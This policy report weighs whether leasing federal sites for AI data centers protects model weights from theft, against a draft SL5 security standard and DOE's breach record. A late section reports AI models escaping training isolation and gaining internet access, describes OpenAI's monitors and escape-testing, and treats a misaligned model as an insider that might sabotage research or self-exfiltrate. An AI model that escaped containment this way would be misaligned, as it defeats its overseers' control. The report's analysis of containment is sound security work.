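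Power is the biggest obstacle to finishing the campus. OpenAI says the first 800 megawatts can run largely on AEP's existing equipment, but that is only about a tenth of what it has leased. The rest needs new gas plants and transmission lines. SB Energy said in its November filing that the gas plants were not yet financed or built. Ohio's siting board has scheduled hearings on December 10 and January 6 for a 1.77-gigawatt plant, but a 5-gigawatt plant had not reached the application stage by mid-November. SB Energy also planned to raise money through an IPO, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that it might slip into next year.

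Paducah has a similar problem on a smaller scale. When DOE sought offers there, it described the site's potential as somewhat more than 500 megawatts, but Brookfield's campus needs 1.8 gigawatts. NextEra's gas plant is meant to fill the gap, but when DOE announced the deal, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

Contamination limits which land is ready. DOE projects that the Paducah cleanup will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The work includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of polluted groundwater. If Brookfield finishes on time, cleanup will continue elsewhere on the site for another 34 years. Portsmouth is also in the middle of a long cleanup. SB Energy would not have to wait for it on private land, which may be one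 reason for the move, though the company has not given its reasons.

The private land also led to a delay. The Permitting Council (2026) had put the campus on the government's fast track for large projects in June, describing it as a "frontier training AI data center". In late September it announced that a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers would be late because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. SB Energy told Forster that it had several reasons for dropping the parcels, including keeping the rest of the development contiguous.

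Local opposition is widespread, but its effect on these projects is harder to show. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania that Cook cites, about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, but these don't apply in the city, and DOE did not cite them when it turned down the proposals. Heatmap News' *The Most Important Data Center Election You’ve Never Heard Of* (2026) reported in October that, near Paducah, an agreement about community benefits might decide the race for the top job in McCracken County. At Portsmouth, OpenAI and SB Energy have each promised $40 million for community projects. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of the campus, but they indicate that the companies take the risk of local resistance seriously.

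### What officials say the sites are good for

DOE praised Paducah for its transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land. Williams described Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Paducah in nearly the same terms and also cited transport routes. Neither account mentions guards, fences or staff with security clearances, although DOE had advertised its land in 2025 as secure.

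Officials say the projects will benefit national security. DOE said Portsmouth would support research that includes national security applications, Newsday (2026) reported. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said the Savannah River project would strengthen national security and American leadership in AI. On this view, the country becomes safer by having more computing power than China. A stolen model would undercut that advantage, but neither statement addresses theft.

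The technical commitments in the announcements are about reliability. OpenAI and Nvidia promise a joint paper on keeping a very large computer cluster running without interruption, and the Army wants backup power. Both would help if someone attacked the grid, but neither would stop a spy from copying model weights.

The sites may have some protection that the parties have chosen not to publicize. A sensible developer would not describe its guard force in a press release, and DOE could write security duties into the ground leases. But if the government were supplying an expensive security service, DOE would have an obvious reason to mention it, since it advertises nearly everything else the sites offer. There is no evidence of such a service so far, so SB Energy, Brookfield and their tenants most likely pay for their own security, as they would anywhere else.

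| Site | Developer and AI tenant | Size and reported cost | Timetable | Status | Government security service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy; OpenAI | About 8 GW of IT capacity; up to $500 billion | First 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | OpenAI has 20-year leases; DOE ground lease unfinished in August 2026; most buildings planned off federal land | None announced |
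| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power; no tenant named | 1.8 GW; over $100 billion | Complete in 2031 | Developer chosen; DOE ground lease unfinished in August 2026 | None announced |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum; no tenant named | 1 GW; no cost reported | No date reported | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease | None reported |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two parcels, about 245 acres | None | DOE turned down proposals for now | No deal |
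| Idaho National Laboratory | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Proposals were due in November 2025; outcome unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Nine Army bases | Not yet chosen | Depends on proposals | Proposals due January 18, 2027 | 25-year leases on offer, power plant required | None reported |

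## Which attacks a protected site stops

Guards at a federal site would help most against people who try to break in. They would do much less against an employee with a valid badge, a chip altered before delivery, or a hacker on another continent. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 sets out defenses against all of these, and a developer could build most of them on private land. The main exceptions are security clearances and classified intelligence about planned thefts, which only a government can provide.

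### How the draft SL5 standard works

The SL5 Task Force plans to build prototypes as well as write rules, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Philip Reiner, who runs IST, is a member. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA) contributed to the draft, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

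The design starts with a company network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", sealed-off groups of computers that hold the model weights. Any work that touches the weights directly, such as training or running a model, happens in an enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Researchers can try out less polished code elsewhere on the isolated network.

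All of this equipment sits in "red zones", which are rooms built largely to the government's rules for SCIFs.

### Physical entry

A red zone can have no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. Alarms require a response within 15 minutes if staff lock the secrets in approved containers when they leave, and within five minutes if they don't. Running computers can't go in a safe, so the five-minute limit would probably apply to a data center.

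A guarded site could supply that response, since a weapons site or military base already has an armed force on duty. But a guard driving at 40 miles an hour covers just over three miles in five minutes, so a data center on a site as large as Savannah River might need its own guard post, just as it would on private land.

Federal guards also have legal powers that a company can't buy. The Atomic Energy Act lets DOE authorize guards, including contractors' employees, to carry firearms and make arrests. Private guards can carry guns too, but in most states they have little more power to arrest people than other citizens do. But DOE's guards can make arrests only to enforce the act or laws about federal property. A tenant would own its computers, so it is unclear how far the guards' arrest powers would apply inside a private data center.

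### Insiders

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for government clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview employees and their references. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level can enter a red zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights.

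The two-person rules limit what one disloyal employee can do, and they work equally well in any building. Vetting is harder for a company to do alone. If a foreign intelligence service has approached an engineer's relatives abroad, a US agency might know, but a background-check firm almost certainly would not. Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and say that companies may still need the government's help. They also say it is unresolved how to screen foreign staff to the same standard and how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois allow.

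The draft suggests that the help could come through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. None of these requires the developer to move to federal land. Defense contractors already employ cleared staff in their own buildings.

### Tampered hardware

Someone could alter a server or chip in the factory, on the way to the data center, or after it arrives. The draft therefore requires companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, check for counterfeits, and inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays, before use and periodically afterward. They must also test the security features on a sample of the AI chips before accepting delivery.

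Much of the protection has to be in the chips. The draft requires AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, deny their host server access to their contents, encrypt what they send to each other, and resist tampering. With such chips, a thief who took over the server still could not read the weights.

Commercial chips did not yet meet these requirements when the draft came out. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on the server's main processor for some of the protection, and chipmakers had not designed commercial chips to withstand physical attacks. Adding such features takes years because chipmakers have to design them in before manufacturing starts. Until then, a guarded site would partly substitute for them by keeping strangers away from the machines, but it would not protect against a chip that someone altered before delivery.

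Shared buildings make physical tampering easier. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman and Shah 2026) warns that American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same building. A spy could enter as a customer and plant a device or alter another tenant's hardware. Whoever owns the land, a developer can avoid this risk by renting whole buildings, as OpenAI's affiliate has done at Portsmouth.

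The government can offer companies access to its Trusted Foundry program, which approves chip suppliers for sensitive work and is open to companies only when they are working under a government contract. The draft suggests using the program for some components, not as a source of complete AI systems.

### Signals leaking from equipment

Computers give off radio waves, and the power they draw varies with the work they are doing. A skilled eavesdropper can sometimes extract information from either. Nobody is likely to collect terabytes of weights this way, but an eavesdropper could steal an encryption key, which may be only a few hundred bits long.

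The government's code name for these defenses is TEMPEST. The draft requires radio shielding around each red zone and filters on its power supply, and it bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Racks that process the protected models need their own shielded cabinets, which reduce signal power by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold, across a wide range of frequencies. Data cables that run from an enclave out of the red zone must go through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the data is encrypted.

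A fence helps by keeping listeners farther away. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so moving a listener from 50 meters to 500 meters weakens the signal a hundredfold, or by 20 decibels. The shielded cabinet weakens it a hundred million times more than that, and a developer can install one anywhere.

### Network intrusion

The draft's main defense against hackers is to have no outside connection. New data and code still have to get in, so they wait in a separate staging area while software screens them for hidden attacks, and people review at least some of what it flags. This screening is a weak point because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, no existing method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

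If the company has isolated networks at several sites, the links between them pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether even this would protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. Its last line of defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave.

A guarded site does little for any of this except keep people away from the cables and devices. The government could help more by providing encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, which only agencies and their contractors can get.

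### Which defenses need the government

The table sorts these defenses by who can provide them.

| Route to the weights | What a guarded site supplies | What only a government can supply | What a developer can buy or build anywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical entry | Outer fence, patrols, a nearby armed force | Guards with federal arrest powers | Sealed rooms, mantraps, alarms, hired guards |
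| Insiders | Gate checks, which employees pass | Clearances, warnings from counterintelligence | Background checks, two-person rules, monitoring |
| Tampered hardware | Fewer strangers near installed machines | Trusted Foundry suppliers, intelligence about tampering | Inspections, tests, tamper-resistant chips once they exist |
| Leaking signals | Distance from listeners | Official accreditation of shielded rooms | Shielded rooms and cabinets, power filters |
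| Network intrusion | Physical protection for cables and devices | NSA-certified encryption devices, classified threat intelligence | Isolated networks, signed code, limits on outgoing data |

Most of what only a government can supply does not depend on the site. For example, officials could inspect a company's shielded rooms anywhere. That could be quite valuable, because under the draft the company's own security chief would otherwise certify the building. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives the same assurance as government accreditation.

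The priorities in Gekker and colleagues are consistent with this. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which steps would do most for AI security. The top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and the second was better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports. Chips and secure modules that protect weights came fourth and eighth. Guarded sites were not on the list of ten, although the sixth item, joint public and private investment in security, could include them.

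### How a limit on outgoing data protects weights

A limit on outgoing data doesn't have to detect a thief to work. It just makes the theft take too long. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so:

days to send one terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ (bits per second × 86,400)

| Limit on outgoing data | Days to send one terabyte | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.009 | 13 minutes |
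| 1 gigabit per second | 0.09 | 2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 0.93 | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 | 2½ years |
| 10 kilobits per second | 9,259 | 25 years |

Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose a rate that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A low enough rate gives the company time to notice the theft. At 100 kilobits per second, newer models would also probably overtake the stolen one before the thief had finished copying it. A cautious company would base the calculation on the smallest copy worth stealing. If a thief could make do with a compressed version a quarter of the size, a theft that would have taken three months would take about three weeks.

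The bandwidth limit protects weights because they are so large, but a one-megabyte document describing a new training method could be sent out in 80 seconds at 100 kilobits per second. The limit also does not stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, so an enclave needs the physical and personnel rules too.

A device that limits outgoing data to one megabit per second takes 93 days to let a terabyte out, whether it is on an Army base or in an office park. The limit works only if all outgoing data passes through the device and nobody can replace it or raise the limit. Building the limit into hardware prevents hackers from changing it remotely, and a locked red zone keeps intruders away from it. A fence around the whole site adds another barrier, but the developer could build the device and the red zone without the government.

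### Why a service is harder to isolate than training or storage

A stored model is the easiest to isolate because the developer can set the limit on outgoing data to zero until it needs the model again.

Training also requires little data to leave the enclave. Engineers mostly want measurements, test results and samples of the model's output, and the draft suggests ways to shrink these further, such as summarizing results inside the enclave. But the draft restricts each enclave to a single facility, which is a problem for developers who spread one training run over several data centers.

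If two data centers train a model together and exchange a one-terabyte update once a day, they need a link of about 93 megabits per second. If the weights also take up one terabyte, that link is fast enough to carry the whole model out in a day. Thiergart and colleagues would instead have staff move the updates on encrypted drives. They admit that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, or at least very different from current practice.

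Isolated training therefore favors one very large campus with enough power for the whole run. Developments like Portsmouth provide this indirect security benefit, but it comes from their size and power supply rather than from federal ownership, and most of the Portsmouth buildings will be on private land anyway.

A public service is different because its purpose is to send data out. Language models produce text in tokens, short chunks of about four characters. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of one megabit per second allows about 625 users at once. A service with a million simultaneous users would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in 83 minutes. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

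The developer could split those users among 100 data centers. Each would then need only 16 megabits per second, and at that rate copying a terabyte out of one would take almost six days. But the developer would have to protect 100 copies of the weights, and a thief would need to steal only one. Every location would need its own sealed rooms, inspected hardware and vetted staff. Putting a whole commercial service on guarded land would take many government sites.

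The draft avoids this problem by keeping every system the public can reach off the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research. They expect such a company to earn a growing share of its money from using its best model internally rather than from selling access to it. They may be right, but OpenAI has said it needs the computers at Portsmouth for its products as well as for training.

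A developer could compromise by keeping its strongest model isolated and selling a weaker one, since the strictest rules apply only to models above a capability threshold that the developer sets. It would earn less from the stronger model, and would probably hesitate to isolate it while rivals were still selling their strongest models.

### OpenAI isolates training without a government host

OpenAI has cut its frontier training off from the live internet, and none of the public accounts mentions a government host. The company announced the policy in October 2026 and, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), cited the current limits of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring, and internet security. It published a fuller account on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

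日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that statement, describes several layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what each model can do, and a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer. Network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to get out. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and stop the run automatically.

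OpenAI built these barriers mainly to contain its models. It reorganized its systems after some models escaped isolation in July, and another model gained limited internet access in September. Many of the barriers would also hinder a thief, who likewise needs a path between the training cluster and the outside world.

The arrangement falls well short of SL5. Cutting off the live internet may not remove every outside connection, and the news reports do not mention SCIF-style rooms or a hardware limit on outgoing data. OpenAI also concedes that more capable models might get through all the layers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese report on the same statement. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks could still be correct, since a full air gap is much more demanding than training without the internet.

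Even this partial isolation was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of research jobs were still on hold at that point until staff could move them to more secure systems. Most of the work concerned software, permissions and network design, so OpenAI would have had to do it even with a government host.

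The isolation also ends before a model is released, when OpenAI lets its own staff use the model for real work. At that stage the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. If the government offered to isolate only the training stage, it would largely duplicate what OpenAI already does. It would add more by supplying what OpenAI's arrangement lacks, such as deeper vetting of the people who run the cluster.

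### What better AI hackers change

AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April for this reason. In August, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI has since required its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra.

Skilled hackers used to be scarce, but anyone with access to a capable model can run many copies of it. Criminal groups may soon be able to attempt operations that once took a state agency. This doesn't help attackers break in physically, so the extra danger comes mostly through the network. For a data center that is still online, spending money on isolating the network probably now improves security more than spending the same amount on guards.

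A guarded site is most valuable to a developer that has already isolated its network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center faces a 20 percent yearly risk of theft over the network and a 2 percent risk from break-ins. Guards who stop every break-in remove about a tenth of the total risk. If the developer then isolates the network and cuts the network risk to 1 percent, the same guards remove two-thirds of the total.

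The simplest defenses also become more attractive as AI gets better at hacking. A model may find flaws in complicated software faster than people can fix them, but a weight enclave runs as little software as possible, and its limit on outgoing data is set in hardware. Defenders also have AI, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and a developer would need the same amount on an Army base.

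A guarded perimeter also does not protect against the model inside it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. They say many defenses against states would also work against such a model, but their first draft includes none designed specifically for it.

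## How well the government has guarded its own sites and networks

As far as the public record shows, the US government has kept foreign hackers out of its classified networks more reliably than its ordinary ones. Its guards once failed to stop three peace activists from reaching the wall of a uranium storage building, and its program for catching disloyal nuclear staff went more than eight years without some required safeguards. A developer would therefore gain much more from a federal host that put its model on the kind of network the government uses for secrets than from government hosting alone.

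### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. In 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security and was known as one of the most secure facilities in the country. Early on July 28 of that year, three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside and hammered on the wall but did not get in.

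The DOE Office of Inspector General opened an inquiry within days. According to its report, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the alarms went off but the guards handled them badly. An officer near the point of entry checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules forbade because an intruder can see where such a camera is pointing. The camera picked up the activists, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive up noticed the activists only when they walked over to his car to surrender, and then let them take things out of their backpacks.

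Some of the equipment had failed too. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. Y-12, unlike the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, did not rate cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Another device had lost a feature that would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long the feature had been out, because the routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

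One contractor maintained the alarms and cameras while another supplied the guards. Federal officials knew about the repair backlog but thought NNSA's hands-off approach to oversight barred them from intervening. They sent headquarters favorable reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. After NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols and announced plans to cut 70 staff.

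After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the same contractor as the equipment and asked that contractor to justify keeping its contract. The site canceled the job cuts, added barriers around the uranium building and began the repairs, though one repaired camera failed again within days. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that during a follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a test for the guards in a patrol vehicle the day before some of them were due to take it.

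The Y-12 intrusion happened 14 years ago, and a trespasser outside a wall can't copy a model. But Y-12 was guarding bomb material, and a commercial data center would probably get less attention. The tenant would also depend on a guard contractor it had not chosen and could not fire, whereas on private land it could replace a bad one.

Federal supervision of those contractors has also decreased. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, shows that NNSA's federal workforce fell by 236 from a peak of 1,991 in little more than a year. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO found the cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security. After the break-in, the inspector general had warned NNSA to be careful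 about reducing federal oversight, especially of security.

### SolarWinds and SharePoint

In 2020, hackers hid malware in updates to SolarWinds software, which organizations use to manage their networks. Customers who installed the updates, as they were supposed to, let the hackers in. The US government later identified the hackers as Russian intelligence.

The Department of Energy (DOE) was one of the victims of the SolarWinds compromise. *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) stated that the malware was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected essential national security functions, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration. Business networks carry things like email and purchasing records, while DOE keeps its nuclear secrets on separate, classified networks.

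DOE made that statement while its investigation was still under way. The hackers had also hit Sandia and Los Alamos, two nuclear weapons laboratories, according to a Politico report cited in E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*. The inspector general's next review of DOE's cybersecurity covered the months of the attack but drew no conclusions about it, according to Nextgov's *DOE Watchdog Detailed Its Cybersecurity State Amid SolarWinds Hack* (2021). The public evidence that the hackers stayed out of classified systems therefore comes mostly from DOE itself.

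In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been using the flaws since at least July 7, as Salem (2025) reported in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*. An unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) said the victims included NNSA and other parts of DOE. A DOE spokesman told ProPublica that the department was "minimally impacted" and knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information.

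One of the sites involved was NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates the exploitation to July 18, a day before Microsoft released its fixes, so installing updates promptly would not have kept the hackers out.

In November 2026, hackers broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. The breach put a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026). It did not affect classified or mission-critical systems, according to *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (SecurityWeek, 2026). The same month, hackers broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *CIA, ODNI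 unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a source who said the classified systems were unaffected.

In 2008, malware on a flash drive spread to classified military computers, and the Pentagon did not confirm this publicly until 2010. Still, keeping networks separate appears to have limited the damage in all of the more recent cases. A developer could do the same on private land, although the government has far more practice at it.

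These breaches don't show that a tenant on DOE land would be easier to hack. At Oak Ridge, DOE wanted tenants to arrange their own network connections, so DOE's security problems would not automatically become theirs. But a tenant would still have to buy software, which would be no safer on federal land. NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, thinks software makers have done too little about security, according to *Nuclear agency's top IT official* (Wilkinson, 2026).

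### What auditors found on DOE's networks

If DOE ran the computers itself, its own security practices would matter more. Auditors keep finding the same kinds of weakness on its unclassified systems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for fiscal 2025, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. The findings included poor control over who could use various financial systems.

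Part of the problem is that no single office fully controls DOE's cybersecurity. Some sites take direction from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). Some contractors still assessed themselves against outdated requirements, and officials often said that new requirements came with little or no funding. A developer's protection could therefore vary considerably from one DOE site to another.

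DOE also has gaps in how it checks its suppliers. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy’s Exposure to Information Technology* (2026), based on audit work that ended in March 2025, found that DOE had no accurate inventory of its critical software and did not always assess the technology it bought, including from vendors with foreign ownership or influence. The office warns that these gaps expose DOE to malicious or counterfeit equipment. DOE planned to judge its tenants' supply chains at Oak Ridge, a task that would have required the same skills.

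The department has agreed to fix some of these problems. It accepted all 11 recommendations in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), including updating its contracts and completing a list of its information systems. The audit found weak management but does not establish that anyone exploited it, and public audits of unclassified systems provide little evidence about classified ones.

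### DOE's program against insiders

In 2014, DOE set up a program to detect threats from employees, contractors and trusted visitors. A central office, the Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center, was supposed to collect and assess warnings from every site. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy’s Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) found that the center was not working as intended. The center's director said some contractors at the sites had withheld information because they feared losing their contracts. The senior official responsible for the program lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence offices that ran the center. He could have received its referrals through a classified email account but had never asked for one.

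GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found seven required measures still missing after independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. GAO made seven recommendations of its own. By May 2026, it considered five implemented and two partly addressed.

| What GAO recommended | Latest status |
| --- | --- |
| Track the response to reviewers' findings | Partly addressed; GAO is monitoring a new tracking system |
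| Resume annual reports to the secretary | Implemented |
| Let the senior official manage the whole program | Implemented; the central office now reports to that official |
| Adopt one approach across the department | Implemented; local groups have 14 detailed duties instead of four vague ones |
| Spell out what contractors must do | Implemented |
| Identify all the resources that support the program | Implemented; a new order requires it |
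| Assess needs for staff, money and technology | Partly addressed; GAO is waiting to see what the official recommends |

Four of the five completed items depend on an order that DOE rewrote in December 2024. The order clarifies who is in charge, but it is weak evidence that sites now pass on their warnings. The unfinished work on resources may also have become harder, since DOE lost more than 20 percent of its federal staff in 2025.

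The program also might not cover a developer's engineers, who would be employees of a tenant. DOE wrote it for its own workforce, contractors and visitors. Unless the lease extended the program to those engineers, the developer might still have to detect insider threats among them itself.

### Protections that few companies can match

DOE has to defend its weapons secrets against foreign intelligence services every day, while most AI companies have been serious targets for only a few years. It has its own counterintelligence office and can rely on clearance investigations that companies can't run themselves. Cleared people do still leak secrets, though, as Edward Snowden did at the NSA.

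Guards at the weapons sites have equipment that a company would struggle to justify. Once a supervisor reached the scene at Y-12, the site locked down its protected area and sent out tactical teams and armored vehicles. That response came much too late to stop the activists, but it would have made it harder for anyone to leave with stolen material.

DOE also has inspectors who do not work for the contractors they inspect. Its Office of Enterprise Assessments tests security across the department and handles enforcement. The office's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information at the Kansas City plant that reached people who were not authorized to see it or did not need to know it. The disclosure was a security failure, but the government investigated the contractor and held it to account. An AI developer that mishandles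 its weights on private land would not normally face anything similar.

### Incidents at AI developers

The known incidents at AI developers have familiar causes. Contractors at outside firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026, and an engineer employed by Google stole AI secrets.

OpenAI had a breach that looks more like DOE's. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from staff discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the breach more than a year later.

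In the OpenAI and DOE cases, the hackers got into everyday systems but apparently not the most sensitive ones. That is less comforting for an AI developer than for a weapons laboratory, which is supposed to keep its secrets on classified networks. A breach of a developer's "business networks only" could expose years of research.

### Why the known breaches are a biased sample

Counting known breaches is a poor way to compare the government with AI companies. If an agency and a company each suffered ten serious intrusions a year, but the public learned of five at the agency and one at the company, the company would look five times safer. DOE is also much bigger than an AI developer, with about 70,000 contractor staff overseen by NNSA alone, and has had many more decades in which breaches could occur.

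Government auditors publish embarrassing findings that a company could usually keep to itself, but they don't publish everything. DOE released only highlights of the 2026 audit of its cybersecurity management, and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified and available only in redacted form. Congress may also learn about hacks late. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO is expected to flag delays by the Department of Homeland Security in reporting them.

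Secrecy also hides some successes, because counterintelligence officers who stop a spy before anything is stolen may keep quiet to protect their sources. The government would be most reluctant to disclose a theft from a classified network, so the good public record of those networks is somewhat weaker evidence of their security than it appears.

### How much of the record carries over to a tenant

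The case for hosting is strongest when the government puts the model on an isolated classified network and vets the people who can reach it. These are the government's most distinctive strengths, and nothing in the public record suggests that AI developers do either better. DOE's trouble with contractors, repairs and unclassified systems is a reason not to let it run the developer's everyday network. It is also a reason for the developer not to trust a site's physical security on reputation alone. The developer could ask for deadlines for repairing cameras and for the results of surprise drills, which would be better evidence of the site's security than its security budget.

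Most of this record is irrelevant to a tenant that only leases land, because the tenant would get neither the classified network nor the vetting.

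## AI models already running on government and classified computers

Several frontier developers already have models on the government's classified computers. OpenAI put one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2025, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. These systems qualify fully as protected facilities, but they protect only the copy the government uses. The developers still train and sell their models from ordinary data centers.

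### Who owns the computers and who holds the weights

Government employees run some federal computers themselves. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which mostly does unclassified energy research, is the only DOE national laboratory that works this way. At most of the other 16, DOE owns the buildings and computers but hires a contractor to run them. For example, Triad National Security manages Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Agencies can also rent computing from a commercial cloud accredited for secret work, where a company such as Amazon owns and runs the machines.

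| Arrangement | Who builds and pays | Who guards | Who holds the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government owned and run | Agency buys the computer from a manufacturer | Agency's own guards or hired ones | Agency's staff |
| Government owned, contractor run | Agency pays, a manufacturer builds, the contractor operates | Contractor's guards, under government rules | Contractor's staff, on a government machine |
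| Accredited commercial cloud | Cloud company builds and pays, then charges agencies for use | Cloud company, under government rules | Cloud company, on its own machines |

Whichever arrangement an agency chooses, the developer has to give its weights to another organization. At a national laboratory, the contractor's system administrators could probably copy the weights, so the developer relies on their clearances and on DOE's insider threat program. A commercial cloud adds less risk, because the developer often already trains or serves its models on the same company's machines.

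In mid-2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each for work on military AI. The public knows little about these contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the companies' military work using records that The Intercept had to sue to get.

### How OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory opened its Venado supercomputer in 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which can run AI models, and 920 chips for general computing. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. The laboratory said Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore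 and Sandia, would share it.

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer model than o1. A terabyte fits on one portable drive, and a hacker can't intercept a drive carried by hand. Thiergart and colleagues propose much the same method for moving training updates between isolated sites.

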